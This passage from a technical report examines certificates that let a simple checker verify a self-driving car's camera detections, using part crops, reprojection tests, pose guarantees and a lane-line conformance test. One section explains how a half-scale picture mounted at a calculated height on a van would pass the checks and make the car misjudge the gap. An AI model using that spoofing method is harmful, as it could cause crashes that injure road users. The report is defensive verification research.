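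Small parts also give inaccurate distances. If the controller measures the wheel one pixel too small at 40 metres, the calculated distance is about 2 metres too long. At 100 metres, the same mistake adds 15 metres. The gap between two parts is more useful than the size of either. Tail lamps 1.4 metres apart span 42 pixels at 40 metres, where a one-pixel error adds about 1 metre, and 17 pixels at 100 metres, where it adds about 6. The controller should therefore choose parts far apart on the vehicle.

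The crops add little to the amount of data sent. At three bytes per pixel, six crops of 40 by 40 pixels take up about 29 kilobytes, compared with 6.2 megabytes for a whole image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

The table compares five candidates for this camera, using typical dimensions for a European car.

| Part | View from directly behind | Specific to vehicles? | Size and position | Pixels at 40 m and 100 m | Simple test |
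|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | Poor, as the bumper hides most of it | Mostly, but spares and trailers have them too | Diameter varies moderately; front wheels steer | 20 and 8 high | Fair from the side, poor from behind |
| Rear lamps | Good | Weakly for one lamp, better for a pair | Fixed for a given model | Pair: 42 and 17 apart | Good when lit |
| Number plate | Good | Strongly | Standard sizes within a country; position varies by model | 16 × 3 and 6 × 1 | Good at close range |
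| Rear window | Good, but many vans have none | Weakly | Varies by model; often slopes forward | 36 and 14 wide | Poor, because of reflections |
| Body outline | Good | Weakly | Varies by model; loads change it | 54 and 22 wide | Poor, as the program must separate car from background |

### Wheels and the car in front

The patent application proposes wheels as evidence for "the car in front", but little of a wheel is visible from directly behind. From there, a tyre is about 0.2 metres wide, or 6 pixels at 40 metres, and the bumper covers its upper part.

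A car in the next lane is hardly better. Suppose its near side is $x = 2.7$ metres to one side of the camera. The face of its rear wheel, of diameter $D$, lies along the direction of travel, so its width in the image is

$$fx\left(\frac{1}{Z} - \frac{1}{Z+D}\right) \approx \frac{fxD}{Z^2}.$$

The wheel's width in the image is about 20 pixels at 10 metres but only 1.3 at 40 metres, because it falls with the square of the distance. Wheel crops work better for traffic crossing at a junction, where the whole disc faces the camera, and for vehicles close alongside.

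For the car in front, lamps and the number plate are better choices, partly because they are close to the car's rearmost surface. A sloping rear window or the rear axle can be well forward of the bumper. The plate's size also does not depend on the make of car, so it can be used to detect a wrong distance even when the controller has identified the wrong model. The standard spacing of lane lines plays a similar role in the group's lane certificate.

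But plate sizes differ between countries. A European plate is usually 0.52 metres wide and an American one about 0.305 metres. A checker set to the European width would calculate that an American plate 40 metres away was 68 metres away, which is dangerous because the vehicle is closer than calculated.

### Night, rain, dirt and occlusion

At night, wheels, windows and the body outline fade into the background beyond the reach of the headlights. Number plates reflect headlight beams, and lit lamps stand out at long range. Glare spreads into neighbouring pixels, so the image can be used to measure a lamp's centre but not its size. A motorcycle with twin tail lamps can also be mistaken for a more distant car, because lamps 0.35 metres apart at 10 metres span the same 42 pixels as a car's lamps at 40 metres.

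Raindrops on the lens blur the parts of the vehicle behind them. Spray hides the wheels first and then the plate. Reflections break up the edges of the rear window, and a wet road reflects the lamps, so a second pair appears below the real one. Dirt on the vehicle can cover the plate, dim the lamps and make the rim the same colour as the tyre, but it does not change the outline. Dirt on the camera affects any part that appears in the same area of the image.

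Another car between the camera and the vehicle usually hides the wheels and plate but leaves the rear window and roofline visible. A bicycle rack can cover the window, the plate and perhaps one lamp. The pair of lamps is useful because of the spacing between them, which can't be measured when one is hidden.

A good set therefore contains parts that fail for different reasons. For a car seen from behind, both lamps, the plate and the upper corners of the rear window would be a reasonable choice by day. At night the certificate might have to rely on the lamps and plate alone, and support only a shorter claimed distance.

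### Networks that mark named points

The main controller can use any method to find the parts. The most direct is a network trained to mark keypoints, which are named points such as the corner of a lamp.

*ApolloCar3D* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2018) provides a large data set for this purpose, with 5,277 street images containing more than 60,000 cars. It defines 66 points on a car, 16 of them on the rear surface. The paper's network placed 75.4% of the points within ten pixels of the correct position, with an average error of 4.39 pixels for the points it found. People who relabelled images placed 92.4% within ten pixels, with an average error of 2.67 pixels.

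The test behind these figures was lenient. The researchers cut out each car along its true outline beforehand, so the network was not penalised for cars that a detector would have missed. The ten-pixel margin was also wide. In the example above, a whole wheel at 100 metres spans less than ten pixels, although this data set's images are larger, at 3,384 by 2,710 pixels. Accuracy was lowest on unobscured cars, because most of them were far away and small.

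Later researchers have reused the 66 points. *KRONC* (2024) uses an existing type of network, trained on these points, to mark them automatically in car images. *Category-Level Object Shape and Pose Estimation in Less Than a Millisecond* (2025) combines the points with depths from a stereo camera to estimate a car's shape and pose.

*SPARK* (Ebner and Lienkamp, 2026) shows more clearly what keypoints can do when the vehicle's exact shape is known. Ebner and Lienkamp trained a network to mark nine points on an autonomous racing car: the four tyres, a camera housing on top, and the edges of the front and rear wings. Every car in the series has the same design, so they could take the points' real positions from its CAD model.

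A pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. Each point supplies two measurements, its horizontal and vertical positions in the image. Three points supply six measurements but still allow up to four possible poses, so the software needs at least four points. Ebner and Lienkamp chose nine so that four would be visible from any direction.

They trained on 976 images and tested on 245, with cars up to 120 metres away and 58 metres on average.

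| Method | Average precision | Position error | Orientation error | Time per image or scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, points marked by the network | 55.8% | 0.66 m | 0.012 rad (0.7°) | 4.9 ms |
| Camera, points marked by hand | 85.4% | 0.16 m | 0.001 rad | n/a |
| Better of two LiDAR detectors | 98.4% | 0.13 m | 0.075 rad (4.3°) | 31.7 ms |

Average precision combines how many cars a method finds with how many of its reports are right. The large gap between the first two rows means most of the camera's error came from small errors in marking the points, and little came from the geometry. Enlarging the input image helped more than enlarging the network. The camera recorded 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, but the tested network received images reduced to 960 by 960. The crops for a certificate could come from the full-size image even if the detector used a smaller one.

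The results would probably be worse on public roads, where cars differ in shape and bodywork covers more of the tyres. Ebner and Lienkamp also assigned images at random to the training and test sets. They had labelled the recordings at 10 or 20 images per second, so some test images probably had near-duplicates in the training set.

The network estimates positions for all nine points, including those the camera cannot see, and scores whether each is visible. Discarding the points it scored as hidden raised average precision only from 55.5% to 55.8%. The network can apparently estimate where a hidden tyre is from the rest of the car. This is helpful in a race, but a crop from that position would show whatever was in front of the tyre, so it would not be evidence that the tyre is there. A certificate should include only visible parts, and the checker has to examine the pixels as well as the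 coordinates.

Without a stored shape, the same parts constrain the pose much less. *ToosiCubix* (Nasihatkon, Resani and Mehrzadian, 2025) describes a labelling tool that fits a three-dimensional box to a vehicle from about ten mouse clicks on features such as wheels, badges and lamps. A badge on the centreline gives two measurements, but one is needed to solve for its unknown height. A pair of lamps gives four, two of which are needed to solve for the lamps' height and their distance from the centreline. However many features the person marks, the tool must assume typical sizes to determine the vehicle's distance from the camera.

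Views from directly behind the vehicle are a particular problem. In one such example, the fitted box had an overlap score of only 0.37 with the reference box, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding an arrow for the vehicle's direction raised the score to 0.72.

### Recognising parts inside or beside the detector

A detector trained only on whole vehicles may still have learned to respond to wheels. Concept analysis tries to find such knowledge by training a small model to recognise a named concept from the detector's intermediate outputs. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022) turns these outputs into degrees of truth and combines them in logical rules, so that a low score can serve as a warning while the system runs. The demonstration used two detectors and rules about partly hidden pedestrians. The method adds little computation, but its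 scores come from the network they are meant to check, as a detector's own confidence score does.

A separate network avoids that dependence. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, built one that checks each detection in four steps:

1. It cuts the detected box out of the image and resizes it.
2. A filter reduces the crop to edges that depend little on colour and lighting.
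3. A network scores the crop for ten parts, five belonging to people and five to cars (wheel, window, headlight, door and number plate). A second, smaller network uses only these ten scores to decide what the object is.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the answer differs from the detector's.

This design is called a concept bottleneck, because the network bases its final decision on the named parts. On test images from Broden, a collection with labelled object parts, the network judged whether each car part was present with 92.0% to 94.8% accuracy, and identified cars with 90.3% accuracy. Without the edge filter, accuracy on cars was 91.4% in clean images but fell to about 69% in simulated fog, frost and snow. With the filter, it was 87.3% in fog, 80.1% in frost and 77.9% in snow. The weather figures are for whole cars, so they do not show which parts became hardest to identify. Accuracy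 can also overstate how well the network detects parts, since a network that always answered "absent" would score highly on a part that rarely appeared.

The main shortcoming for a certificate is that the network scores the whole box and does not locate the wheel. The score may not depend on the wheel at all. Keser and colleagues trained both networks together, and *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how joint training can let a part score carry other information about the final label. A "wheel" score might then rise because of the road surface around the car.

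A direct test is to cover the part and check whether its score falls. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) applies this test to models that identify birds, where a score for "curved beak" might respond to signs of the species elsewhere in the picture. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tie each concept to a region that a person can inspect, which is closer to what a certificate needs. So far they have tried this on medical images.

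Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, measured what a separate part detector adds, using people instead of vehicles. Their monitor suspects a missed person when it finds a body part outside every detected person, and a false detection when a detected person contains no body part. They compared it with a monitor that used a second whole-person detector. With one of their three detector types, on 11,691 images, the results were:

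| Error in the image | Images with the error | Found using parts | Found using a second person detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one missed person | 3,885 | 1,698 (495 false alarms) | 373 (55 false alarms) |
| At least one false detection | 1,478 | 304 (117 false alarms) | 545 (751 false alarms) |

Parts were much better at revealing missed people than false detections. This may be partly because the researchers counted a detection as false if its box did not match a real person's box closely enough, and a badly drawn box can still contain a real arm. Similarly, a car reported at the wrong distance still has real lamps. A certificate therefore has to show that the parts exist and that they are where the claimed pose puts them.

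Schwaiger and colleagues also tried a single network that learned to detect people and body parts together. It produced fewer false detections, but the monitor flagged only 54 of the 943 images that still contained a false detection, probably because the two outputs of a shared network tend to be wrong together.

### Why influential pixels are not evidence

Attribution maps make it possible to choose image regions without labelling any parts. They give each pixel a number for its influence on the network's output. The simplest kind measures how much the detection score $s$ changes when pixel $x_i$ changes slightly, $|\partial s / \partial x_i|$. Others are made by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how far the score drops. The controller could crop the most influential region and send it.

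Choosing a crop from an ordinary attribution map may add very little for detectors, because the crop would often be roughly the whole detection. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* that these maps typically resemble the box or outline the network has already predicted, so they propose separate explanations for individual concepts.

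Even a precise map would not be evidence of a car, because false detections have influential pixels too. If a detector mistakes a shadow on the road for a car, an accurate map will highlight the shadow, correctly showing which pixels produced the output even though there is no car. The checker also has nothing to test, because the highlighted region comes with no name, real size or expected position.

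Such a map can still explain the error to an engineer. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, record a definition under which something is an explanation only for a particular group of people, and only if it enables them to understand the matter. A checker needs a claim that can turn out to be false, whether or not it understands the detector.

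Carter and colleagues' work on overinterpretation is a reason not to rely on checking whether a network still reports a car when it is given only the selected region. Overinterpretation is their term for a network's confidence in image fragments that are meaningless to people. Such a fragment may be sufficient for the network because it often accompanied the right label in training. If most cars in the training images stood beside a kerb, for example, a strip of kerb might be enough. A second run on that strip alone would then repeat the original mistake and appear to confirm it.

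### What named parts cost

Named parts avoid this problem if something other than the detector tests them. If the controller reports that a crop shows the left rear lamp of a certain model, that implies a colour, a size and a position, and the checker can test each of them. The test doesn't depend on which pixels the network used to find the lamp. A name alone is not enough, though. The "wheel" score in Keser and colleagues' monitor comes from a neural network, and nothing else confirms it.

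The labelling takes a lot of work. In Song and colleagues' test of human performance, people took an average of 607 seconds to mark the points in each image. At that rate, labelling all 5,277 images would take about 890 hours, before any checking. The researchers also hired modellers to build 34 car models by hand. Even so, the labellers made mistakes, mainly because they could not remember what all 66 points meant. A certificate for the car in front might need only six to ten points, which would make labelling faster and reduce mistakes.

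Song and colleagues found that their keypoint method produced more accurate poses than one that estimated pose directly, but it found fewer cars. Cars of unusual appearance were especially likely to be missed or given the wrong pose. Their 34 car models cover saloons, coupés, minivans, SUVs and other people carriers, but no lorries, buses or motorcycles.

A controller that cannot identify enough parts cannot produce a valid certificate, so the car brakes. Suppose one vehicle in 200 has no stored model or has its parts hidden, and the car comes up behind a new vehicle every two minutes. It would brake needlessly about once every seven hours of driving. Accepting weaker evidence for unusual vehicles would reduce the needless braking, but a faulty controller could then report an ordinary car as unusual and be given the easier test.

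## Checking the parts against a known vehicle shape

Once the main controller has found enough named parts, the checker can test whether they are where the claimed vehicle would put them. Jackson and colleagues do not describe such a test, so the version here combines their wheel proposal with standard camera geometry. The certificate needs three things besides the crops:

- the number of a stored *vehicle shape model*, which lists the position $X_i$ of each part in metres from a fixed point on the vehicle;
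- a claimed *pose* $(R, t)$, where the matrix $R$ gives the vehicle's orientation relative to the camera and the vector $t$ gives its position;
- an *observed image point* $u_i$ for each part, which is where the controller found it.

For each part, the checker calculates where the claim puts it in the image and compares that with the observed point:

$$p_i = K(RX_i + t), \qquad \hat{u}_i = \left(\frac{p_{i,1}}{p_{i,3}},\ \frac{p_{i,2}}{p_{i,3}}\right), \qquad \lVert \hat{u}_i - u_i \rVert \le r.$$

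The expression $RX_i + t$ is the part's position relative to the camera. The matrix $K$ contains the focal length and the image centre, and converts metres to pixels. Dividing by the depth $p_{i,3}$ makes distant parts appear closer together. The left side of the inequality is the reprojection error, and the checker rejects the certificate if any part's error exceeds the tolerance $r$.

Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above the road, with a focal length of 1,200 pixels. A car is 40 metres ahead, and its right rear lamp is 0.7 metres from the car's centreline and 0.9 metres above the road, which is 0.5 metres below the camera. The lamp should appear $1200 \times 0.7/40 = 21$ pixels to the right of the image centre and $1200 \times 0.5/40 = 15$ pixels below it. If the controller reports 45 metres instead, the predicted position is 18.7 pixels to the right and 13.3 below, an error of 2.9 pixels.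 The check would catch this wrong distance with a tolerance of 2 pixels but not with a tolerance of 3.

Even a tolerance of 2 pixels leaves some room for error. If the controller can also adjust the claimed height of the car, it can remove the vertical error, and the two lamps then fit any claimed distance up to $840/(21-2) = 44.2$ metres. The checker has to allow for this possible overestimate before deciding whether the car can stop.

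### What the checker must not take on trust

The calculation takes about 15 multiplications and divisions per part. Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025) use a simpler form in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*. They make the tolerance a square instead of a circle and multiply through by the depth, which leaves four linear inequalities per point and no division. This requires the depth to be positive, so they also require every point to be in front of the camera.

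The checker must also confirm that $R$ is a true rotation, because a faulty controller could send a matrix that enlarges the car as well as rotating it. A car enlarged by 10% and placed 10% further away projects to exactly the same pixels. The checker should store the shape models itself and accept only a model number from the controller. At 12 bytes per point, 2,000 models with 66 points each take up only about 1.6 megabytes.

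The camera's calibration belongs in the trusted base for the same reason. In Jackson and colleagues' lane certificate, the controller supplies the matrix that converts between the camera image and a view from above. A wrong matrix could make badly placed lines look parallel and correctly spaced.

The strength of the test also depends on the number of parts. A pose has six unknowns and each part gives two measurements, so $N$ parts leave $2N - 6$ measurements to test the claim. Three parts leave none, and a controller can usually find a pose that fits even if one of the parts is a mistake. Six parts leave six, although the freedom to choose among many shape models weakens the test somewhat.

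### The controller's search

The controller has the harder task of finding a shape and pose that pass the check. *Making self driving cars safer through keener robot perception*, a Space War article about Heng Yang's research at MIT, describes the usual method. A keypoint network marks the car's parts, then an optimisation program rotates and shifts a three-dimensional model of the car until its points line up with the marks.

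The network sometimes marks the wrong thing, and one bad point can skew the whole fit. A common remedy is to fit a pose to a few randomly chosen points, count how many of the others agree, and repeat. If half the points are wrong, a random set of four is entirely right only once in 16 tries, so the program needs about 70 tries for a 99% chance of drawing a good set. The program may have to repeat this for every plausible shape model, while the checker tests only the resulting fit. Yang and Pavone (2023) warn in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* that such methods often fail without notice.

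### Two ways to calculate distance

The general check combines two simpler estimates, which are useful to separate because they go wrong for different reasons. For a level camera at height $H$ above a flat road, a wheel that touches the road at distance $Z$ appears $y = fH/Z$ pixels below the horizon. A vehicle of width $W$ spans $w = fW/Z$ pixels. Therefore

$$Z = \frac{fH}{y} \qquad \text{and} \qquad Z = \frac{fW}{w}.$$

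With $f = 1{,}200$ pixels, $H = 1.4$ metres, $W = 1.8$ metres and a car 40 metres ahead, $y$ is 42 pixels and $w$ is 54 pixels. The table gives the distance each formula would produce after a single error, for cars that are really 40 and 100 metres away.

| Error | Road contact, 40 m | Width, 40 m | Road contact, 100 m | Width, 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement one pixel too small | 41.0 m | 40.8 m | 106.3 m | 104.9 m |
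| Camera tilted down 0.1° more than assumed | 42.1 m | 40.0 m | 114.2 m | 100.0 m |
| Road 0.2 m higher at the car ahead | 46.7 m | 40.0 m | 116.7 m | 100.0 m |
| Car 0.1 m narrower than its stored width | 40.0 m | 42.4 m | 100.0 m | 105.9 m |

A tilt of 0.1° moves the image by only 2.1 pixels, but the distance calculated with the road-contact formula is then wrong by 2 metres at 40 metres and by 14 metres at 100 metres. Hard braking can dip the car's nose by about 1°. If the software still used the old horizon, it would calculate that a vehicle 40 metres ahead was 80 metres away. The controller can estimate the horizon from each image, for example from where the lane lines converge, but the checker would also need evidence for that estimate.

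Carmakers have long had similar systems. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua describe an adaptive cruise control that calculates distance and closing speed from one camera. They implemented it on a test vehicle and worked out how the camera's geometry limits the accuracy of both measurements. In a later patent application, Stein, Ferencz and Avni reduce the noise by measuring an object's width in several images and smoothing the results before calculating the distance. This works because a car's real width stays the same while errors from bumps and tilting vary between images. It does not help on a long upward slope, where the road-contact error has the same sign in every image.

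The checker can compare the two estimates and reject the certificate if they differ by more than these errors could explain. Agreement between them is better evidence than either alone, because a tilted camera affects only the road-contact estimate and a wrong vehicle width affects only the other estimate.

### The half-size picture

Both estimates can still be wrong together. If every dimension of a scene and every distance from the camera are halved, the image stays the same, because the factor cancels when the projection divides by depth. This scale ambiguity affects any single camera image.

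A half-size picture of a car, 0.9 metres wide and 20 metres away with its wheels 0.7 metres above the road, appears $1200 \times 0.9/20 = 54$ pixels wide. Its wheels are 0.7 metres below the camera, so they appear $1200 \times 0.7/20 = 42$ pixels below the horizon. The real car at 40 metres has the same values, so both formulas give 40 metres for the picture.

The picture has to be at the right height to pass. If it stood on the road, its wheels would appear 84 pixels below the horizon. The road-contact formula would give a distance of 20 metres and the width formula 40 metres, so the checker would reject the certificate. With an allowance of 2.1 pixels for camera tilt, the picture's wheels must be within about 3.5 centimetres of the right height.

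A picture at scale $s$ makes both formulas give the same wrong distance whenever its wheels are $(1-s)H$ above the road. This height does not depend on distance, so a half-scale picture mounted correctly on the back of a van would keep passing the check as the gap opened and closed, and the estimated gap would always be twice the true one. This should rarely happen by chance on ordinary roads, but someone who wanted to cause a crash could measure the camera's height and position a picture to match.

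The full reprojection check is no better at distinguishing the picture from a real car. A real car has depth, so parts further forward on the body appear slightly closer together than they would on a flat picture. But at 40 metres, moving a lamp 1 metre forward shifts it by only half a pixel, which is less than any practical tolerance. A good photograph also reproduces most of this shift.

### What more evidence would add

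A second image helps if the checker has data on how far its own car has moved and whether the object is moving. Suppose the picture is on a wall 20 metres away and the car approaches at 20 metres per second. After half a second the wall is 10 metres away and the picture has grown from 54 pixels wide to 108. A real car with those widths would have gone from 40 metres away to 20, so it must have reversed towards the camera at 20 metres per second, which the checker could reject as absurd.

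The test is much weaker if the picture is on a van, because the speed of the vehicle ahead is unknown. If the van travels at 15 metres per second and the car behind it at 20, the gap shrinks from 20 metres to 15 in one second, and the picture then spans 72 pixels. A full-size car that started 40 metres ahead and travelled at 10 metres per second, a normal speed for a car, would now be 30 metres away and would also span 72 pixels. If the van and the car behind it travel at the same speed, the picture doesn't change and the second image adds no information.

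The ambiguity does not affect the time until a collision. In the example, closing a gap of 20 metres at 5 metres per second and closing one of 40 metres at 10 both take 4 seconds. *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, by Dagan, Mano and colleagues, calculates this time to contact directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image. A checker could do the same without any stored dimensions. But time to contact is of little use when the gap is steady, and a car that mistakes a 20-metre gap for 40 metres may not leave enough room to stop if the van ahead brakes hard.

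One LiDAR reading from the picture's surface would settle the question, because it would measure 20 metres. The reading must come from the same direction as the crop, so the checker needs to know how the LiDAR and the camera are mounted relative to each other. Radar also measures distance, and usually closing speed, but it measures direction less precisely, so it is harder to be sure that the echo came from the same object.

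Jackson and colleagues have tested this remedy on lane lines. They laid one strip of tape on the floor and raised another on a platform, so that the pair looked like a lane from the camera. The test was prompted by an incident in which a Tesla nearly hit a concrete barrier, apparently because its software mistook a reflection along the barrier for a lane line. The certificate included LiDAR points from both lines, and the checker rejected it because the points from the raised tape were not at ground level. The controller did not have to justify its estimate of where the ground was, so that estimate remained in the trusted base.

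A map could supply the slope of the road, which would remove the largest error in the table. It could also list fixed advertising boards, but it would not show what was painted on a van.

### Does a visible part show a clear path to it?

A crop of a wheel is evidence of a clear line of sight to the wheel, much as a LiDAR reading would be. This argument rests on physics and has not been demonstrated for camera certificates. The analogy is also imperfect, because LiDAR measures where the clear line ends, whereas the camera checker infers this from the claimed shape and pose. If the wheel is part of a picture 20 metres away, the line is clear for only 20 metres.

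Crops have one advantage over LiDAR readings, which is that their pixels are adjacent. A crop filled by a tail lamp therefore covers a solid wedge of space, while a LiDAR reading covers only a thin line. An obstacle could still fit between crops, since two crops separated by $g$ pixels leave a gap $gz/f$ metres wide at distance $z$. With 30 pixels between them, an obstacle 0.5 metres wide could stand 20 metres away without blocking either crop, and one 0.25 metres wide could stand at 10 metres. The gap between crops limits the size of an undetected obstacle, as the spacing of LiDAR readings does in the line segment lemma.

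For the car 40 metres ahead, crops that cover only its two tail lamps leave a gap of about 36 pixels between them. At 20 metres from the camera, that gap is about 0.6 metres wide, so an adult could stand there without hiding either crop. Adding the number plate, which is 16 pixels wide and lies between the lamps, reduces the gap on each side of it to about 10 pixels, or 0.17 metres at the same distance. An adult in the same position would then hide part of at least one crop.

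Short obstacles are harder to exclude. With the car 40 metres ahead, the line from the camera to a tail lamp is 1.15 metres above the road at 20 metres, and the line to the point where the tyre meets the road is 0.7 metres above it. No line of sight to the car is lower than that, so no crop of the car can rule out a dog or a fallen crate below 0.7 metres at that distance. Only crops of the road surface cover that space.

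Gaps within an object can also make the evidence misleading. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues imagine a trailer loaded with pipes and a certificate whose LiDAR points lie along lines that pass through the pipes. The points are genuine but make the obstacle seem further away than it is, so the researchers suggest requiring more of them. A camera could also see the wheel of a distant car through the frame of an empty car transporter, and requiring more crops would help only if some of them had to include the frame.

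### Pose estimates with guarantees

Research on certifiable perception aims to attach a guarantee to the pose itself. Much of it comes from Luca Carlone's group at MIT. In its project summary on CPS-VO, a site for research on computer-controlled physical systems, the group promises algorithms with explicit statements of what they require and deliver, and demonstrations on data from self-driving cars. The guarantees differ in kind, and none of those described here would be enough on its own to justify relying on a camera in a car.

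Talak, Peng and Carlone (2022), in *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation*, define a pose estimate as correct if it is within a set distance of the true pose. They show that an estimate is correct if it is consistent with the sensor data and the known shape (*observable correctness*) and the data are sufficient to determine a single pose (*non-degeneracy*). Their example of degenerate data is a cap with so little visible that several poses fit equally well.

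The reprojection check tests something like observable correctness, but it has no counterpart to non-degeneracy. It needs one because different combinations of distance and angle can make the back of a car look nearly the same. Turning the car by 20° makes its lamps appear 6% closer together, as does moving it 6% further away. A claim that the turned car is square-on would therefore overestimate a distance of 40 metres by about 2.6 metres. When visible, parts further forward, such as a front wheel, would help to distinguish the two cases.

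Talak and colleagues' guarantee also depends on depth data, for example from LiDAR, and on an exact model of the object. Depth data remove the scale ambiguity, so the result does not directly apply to a single camera. Talak and colleagues tested the method on ShapeNet, a collection of computer models of objects such as chairs and caps, and on YCB, a set of images with depth data.

Yang and Pavone do use ordinary camera images. They apply conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a network's past errors into a margin for its next answer. In their version:

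1. The network marks the object's points in 200 labelled images that were not used for training.
2. Each image receives a score based on its worst point. A point's score is its error in pixels multiplied by the network's confidence, so confident mistakes count for more.
3. For a 90% guarantee, the method takes the 20th largest of the 200 scores as a threshold.
4. In a new image, it draws a circle around each marked point, with a radius equal to the threshold divided by the network's confidence.

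With probability at least 90%, all the true points lie inside their circles. When they do, the true pose is in the set of poses that project every part into its circle and place the part in front of the camera. This set can be large, and in difficult images Yang and Pavone could not exclude a rotation error of 180°.

The 90% figure holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the 200 calibration images, meaning that the order of all 201 images carries no information. Yang and Pavone point out that images from a single video generally fail this condition, and a car's camera produces video. The figure is also an average over conditions, so it could be 95% on dry days and 60% on wet nights.

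The tests used 1,214 images of eight objects on a table. The measured coverage was generally within five percentage points of the target. The test images included the 200 used for calibration, which would have brought the measured coverage slightly closer to the target.

A 90% guarantee is also far too weak for a car. At ten images a second, it allows one failure a second on average. A limit of one failure in a million images would allow one about every 28 hours of driving, but the method would need at least 999,999 calibration images to produce a finite circle at that level. These images would have to come from separate scenes, since consecutive frames are not independent.

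Shaikewitz and colleagues replace the complicated set of poses with a single ellipsoid that contains it. Earlier methods used spheres, which can't show that a single camera locates an object much less accurately in distance than from side to side. Their translation bounds were substantially smaller than those of earlier work on two sets of object images and in a drone-tracking test. They too assume a known shape and reliable limits on the errors in the marked points.

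They also show how quickly confidence can fall as points are added. If ten points each have a 90% chance of being within their limits, the chance that all ten are is 35% if the errors are independent, and the guarantee falls to zero in the worst case. They present this as a correction to Yang and Pavone, but it does not seem to apply there, because Yang and Pavone calibrate on the worst point in each image, so their 90% already covers all the points together. A designer of a vehicle certificate should also calibrate on the worst point.

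Researchers have also studied whether changes to the image could make the result wrong. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) describes earlier work on certifying pose estimation as relatively limited and criticises the most similar study for verifying the network in isolation and only against very slight changes.

A checker needs to know how near the vehicle could be. According to Yang and Pavone, testing whether a given pose belongs to their set only requires checking inequalities. Passing this test shows that the claimed distance is possible, but a pose 10 metres nearer may be possible too. Finding the limits of the set took them about 8 seconds per image, or about a tenth of a second for looser limits. The controller could perhaps do that calculation and send the checker a proof of the result. The ellipsoid method finds multipliers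 that combine the inequalities into the desired bound, and checking the multipliers is much easier than finding them. This approach is only a suggestion, but it would fit certified control well.

### Wrong models, trailers and modified vehicles

All of these methods depend on the stored shape being right. Suppose the car ahead is 40 metres away and the controller identifies it as a model with the same proportions that is 10% larger. The parts then fit perfectly at 44 metres. The only sign of the error is that the wheels meet the road 42 pixels below the horizon in the image, when at 44 metres they should meet it 38.2 pixels below. A camera tilt of 0.18° would explain the difference, so the checker can catch the mistake only if its estimate of the tilt is more accurate than that.

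A more cautious checker would ignore the exact model and assume the width of the narrowest car likely to appear. Japan limits its smallest class of car to 1.48 metres in width. A car that spans 54 pixels and is at least that wide must be at least $1200 \times 1.48/54 = 32.9$ metres away. This is 7 metres less than the true distance, but the checker no longer has to identify the make. It must still recognise that the object is a car, since a motorcycle or a picture can be narrower.

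Trailers are more dangerous than wrong models because the checker can get the car's shape and pose right and still miss the trailer. Suppose a car 40 metres ahead is towing a flat trailer whose rear edge is 36 metres away and 0.6 metres above the road. The trailer's bed extends at that height almost to the car, so a camera 1.4 metres up can see only the parts of the car above about 0.6 metres. The tail lamps and number plate fit the stored shape exactly, and the checker accepts 40 metres, although the vehicle carrying the camera would hit the trailer after 36. Requiring an image crop that shows a tyre meeting the road would expose the problem, because the trailer hides that point. However, this rule would also reject many ordinary cars whose tyres are hidden by spray or another vehicle.

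Most modifications to a vehicle instead cause false rejections. At 40 metres, raising a pickup's suspension by 15 centimetres moves its lamps up by 4.5 pixels relative to the points where its tyres touch the road. With a tolerance of 2 pixels, a certificate that includes both the lamps and the contact points would probably fail, and the car behind would brake even though its detector had located the pickup correctly. Widening the tolerance to 5 pixels would prevent this, but the lamps alone would then fit a claimed distance of up to 52.5 metres.

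## Checking what each image region shows

The reprojection check compares where each part should appear in the image with where the main controller reports it, but a faulty controller can derive both positions from the same mistake. If it wrongly reports a car 40 metres ahead, it can calculate where that car's lamps and wheels would appear and report those points. The reprojection error is then zero, although the road is empty. Only the crops could reveal the mistake, so the checker has to check whether a crop from a wheel's predicted position shows a wheel.

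Engineers would normally train a neural network to make that decision. Putting a large network in the checker would bring back the original problem, so the designer needs either a test simple enough to verify or a network small enough to prove properties about. Jackson and colleagues chose a simple test for their lane-line certificate, which is the closest implemented example to a check on vehicle crops.

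### The lane-line certificate

The certificate that Jackson and colleagues described in 2021 contains, besides the proposed action:

- the signed camera image;
- the claimed left and right lane boundaries, $L(i)$ and $R(i)$, as second-degree polynomials in a view from above, where $i$ is the distance ahead of the car;
- the matrix that converts between the view from above and the camera's view;
- brightness and colour thresholds for picking out the paint.

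The checker first tests the geometry of the two lines. From points on the left line, it measures the distance to the right line, perpendicular to the left line. This distance must stay nearly constant, and its average must be close to the local standard lane width, which is 12 feet (3.66 metres) on an American freeway. Like the reprojection check, this test checks the claim without using the image.

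The second test, which the group calls the conformance test, compares the claim with the pixels:

1. The checker makes a black-and-white copy of the image. A pixel becomes white if it lies on an edge, where brightness changes sharply, or if it is brighter than a threshold.
2. It converts the claimed lines from the view from above into the camera's view.
3. For each line, it draws a filter, which is a small image with positive values along the claimed line and negative values elsewhere. It blurs the line slightly to allow for small errors, and gives more weight to the part nearest the car.
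4. It slides the filter $F$ over the matching half of the black-and-white image $B$. At each position it multiplies the overlapping values and adds up the results, a calculation called cross-correlation:

$$C(i,j) = \sum_{u,v} F(u,v)\,B(i+u,\,j+v).$$

The highest value of $C$ must occur on the claimed line and exceed a fixed threshold.

The negative values prevent a large bright area from being mistaken for a line. In one dimension, the filter $(-1, 2, -1)$ gives 2 on a thin line with pixels $(0, 1, 0)$ but 0 on a white patch $(1, 1, 1)$.

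To check a lane line, the checker tests for a thin bright stripe in one stated place, which is far easier than searching the whole image for possible lane markings.

### How well it worked

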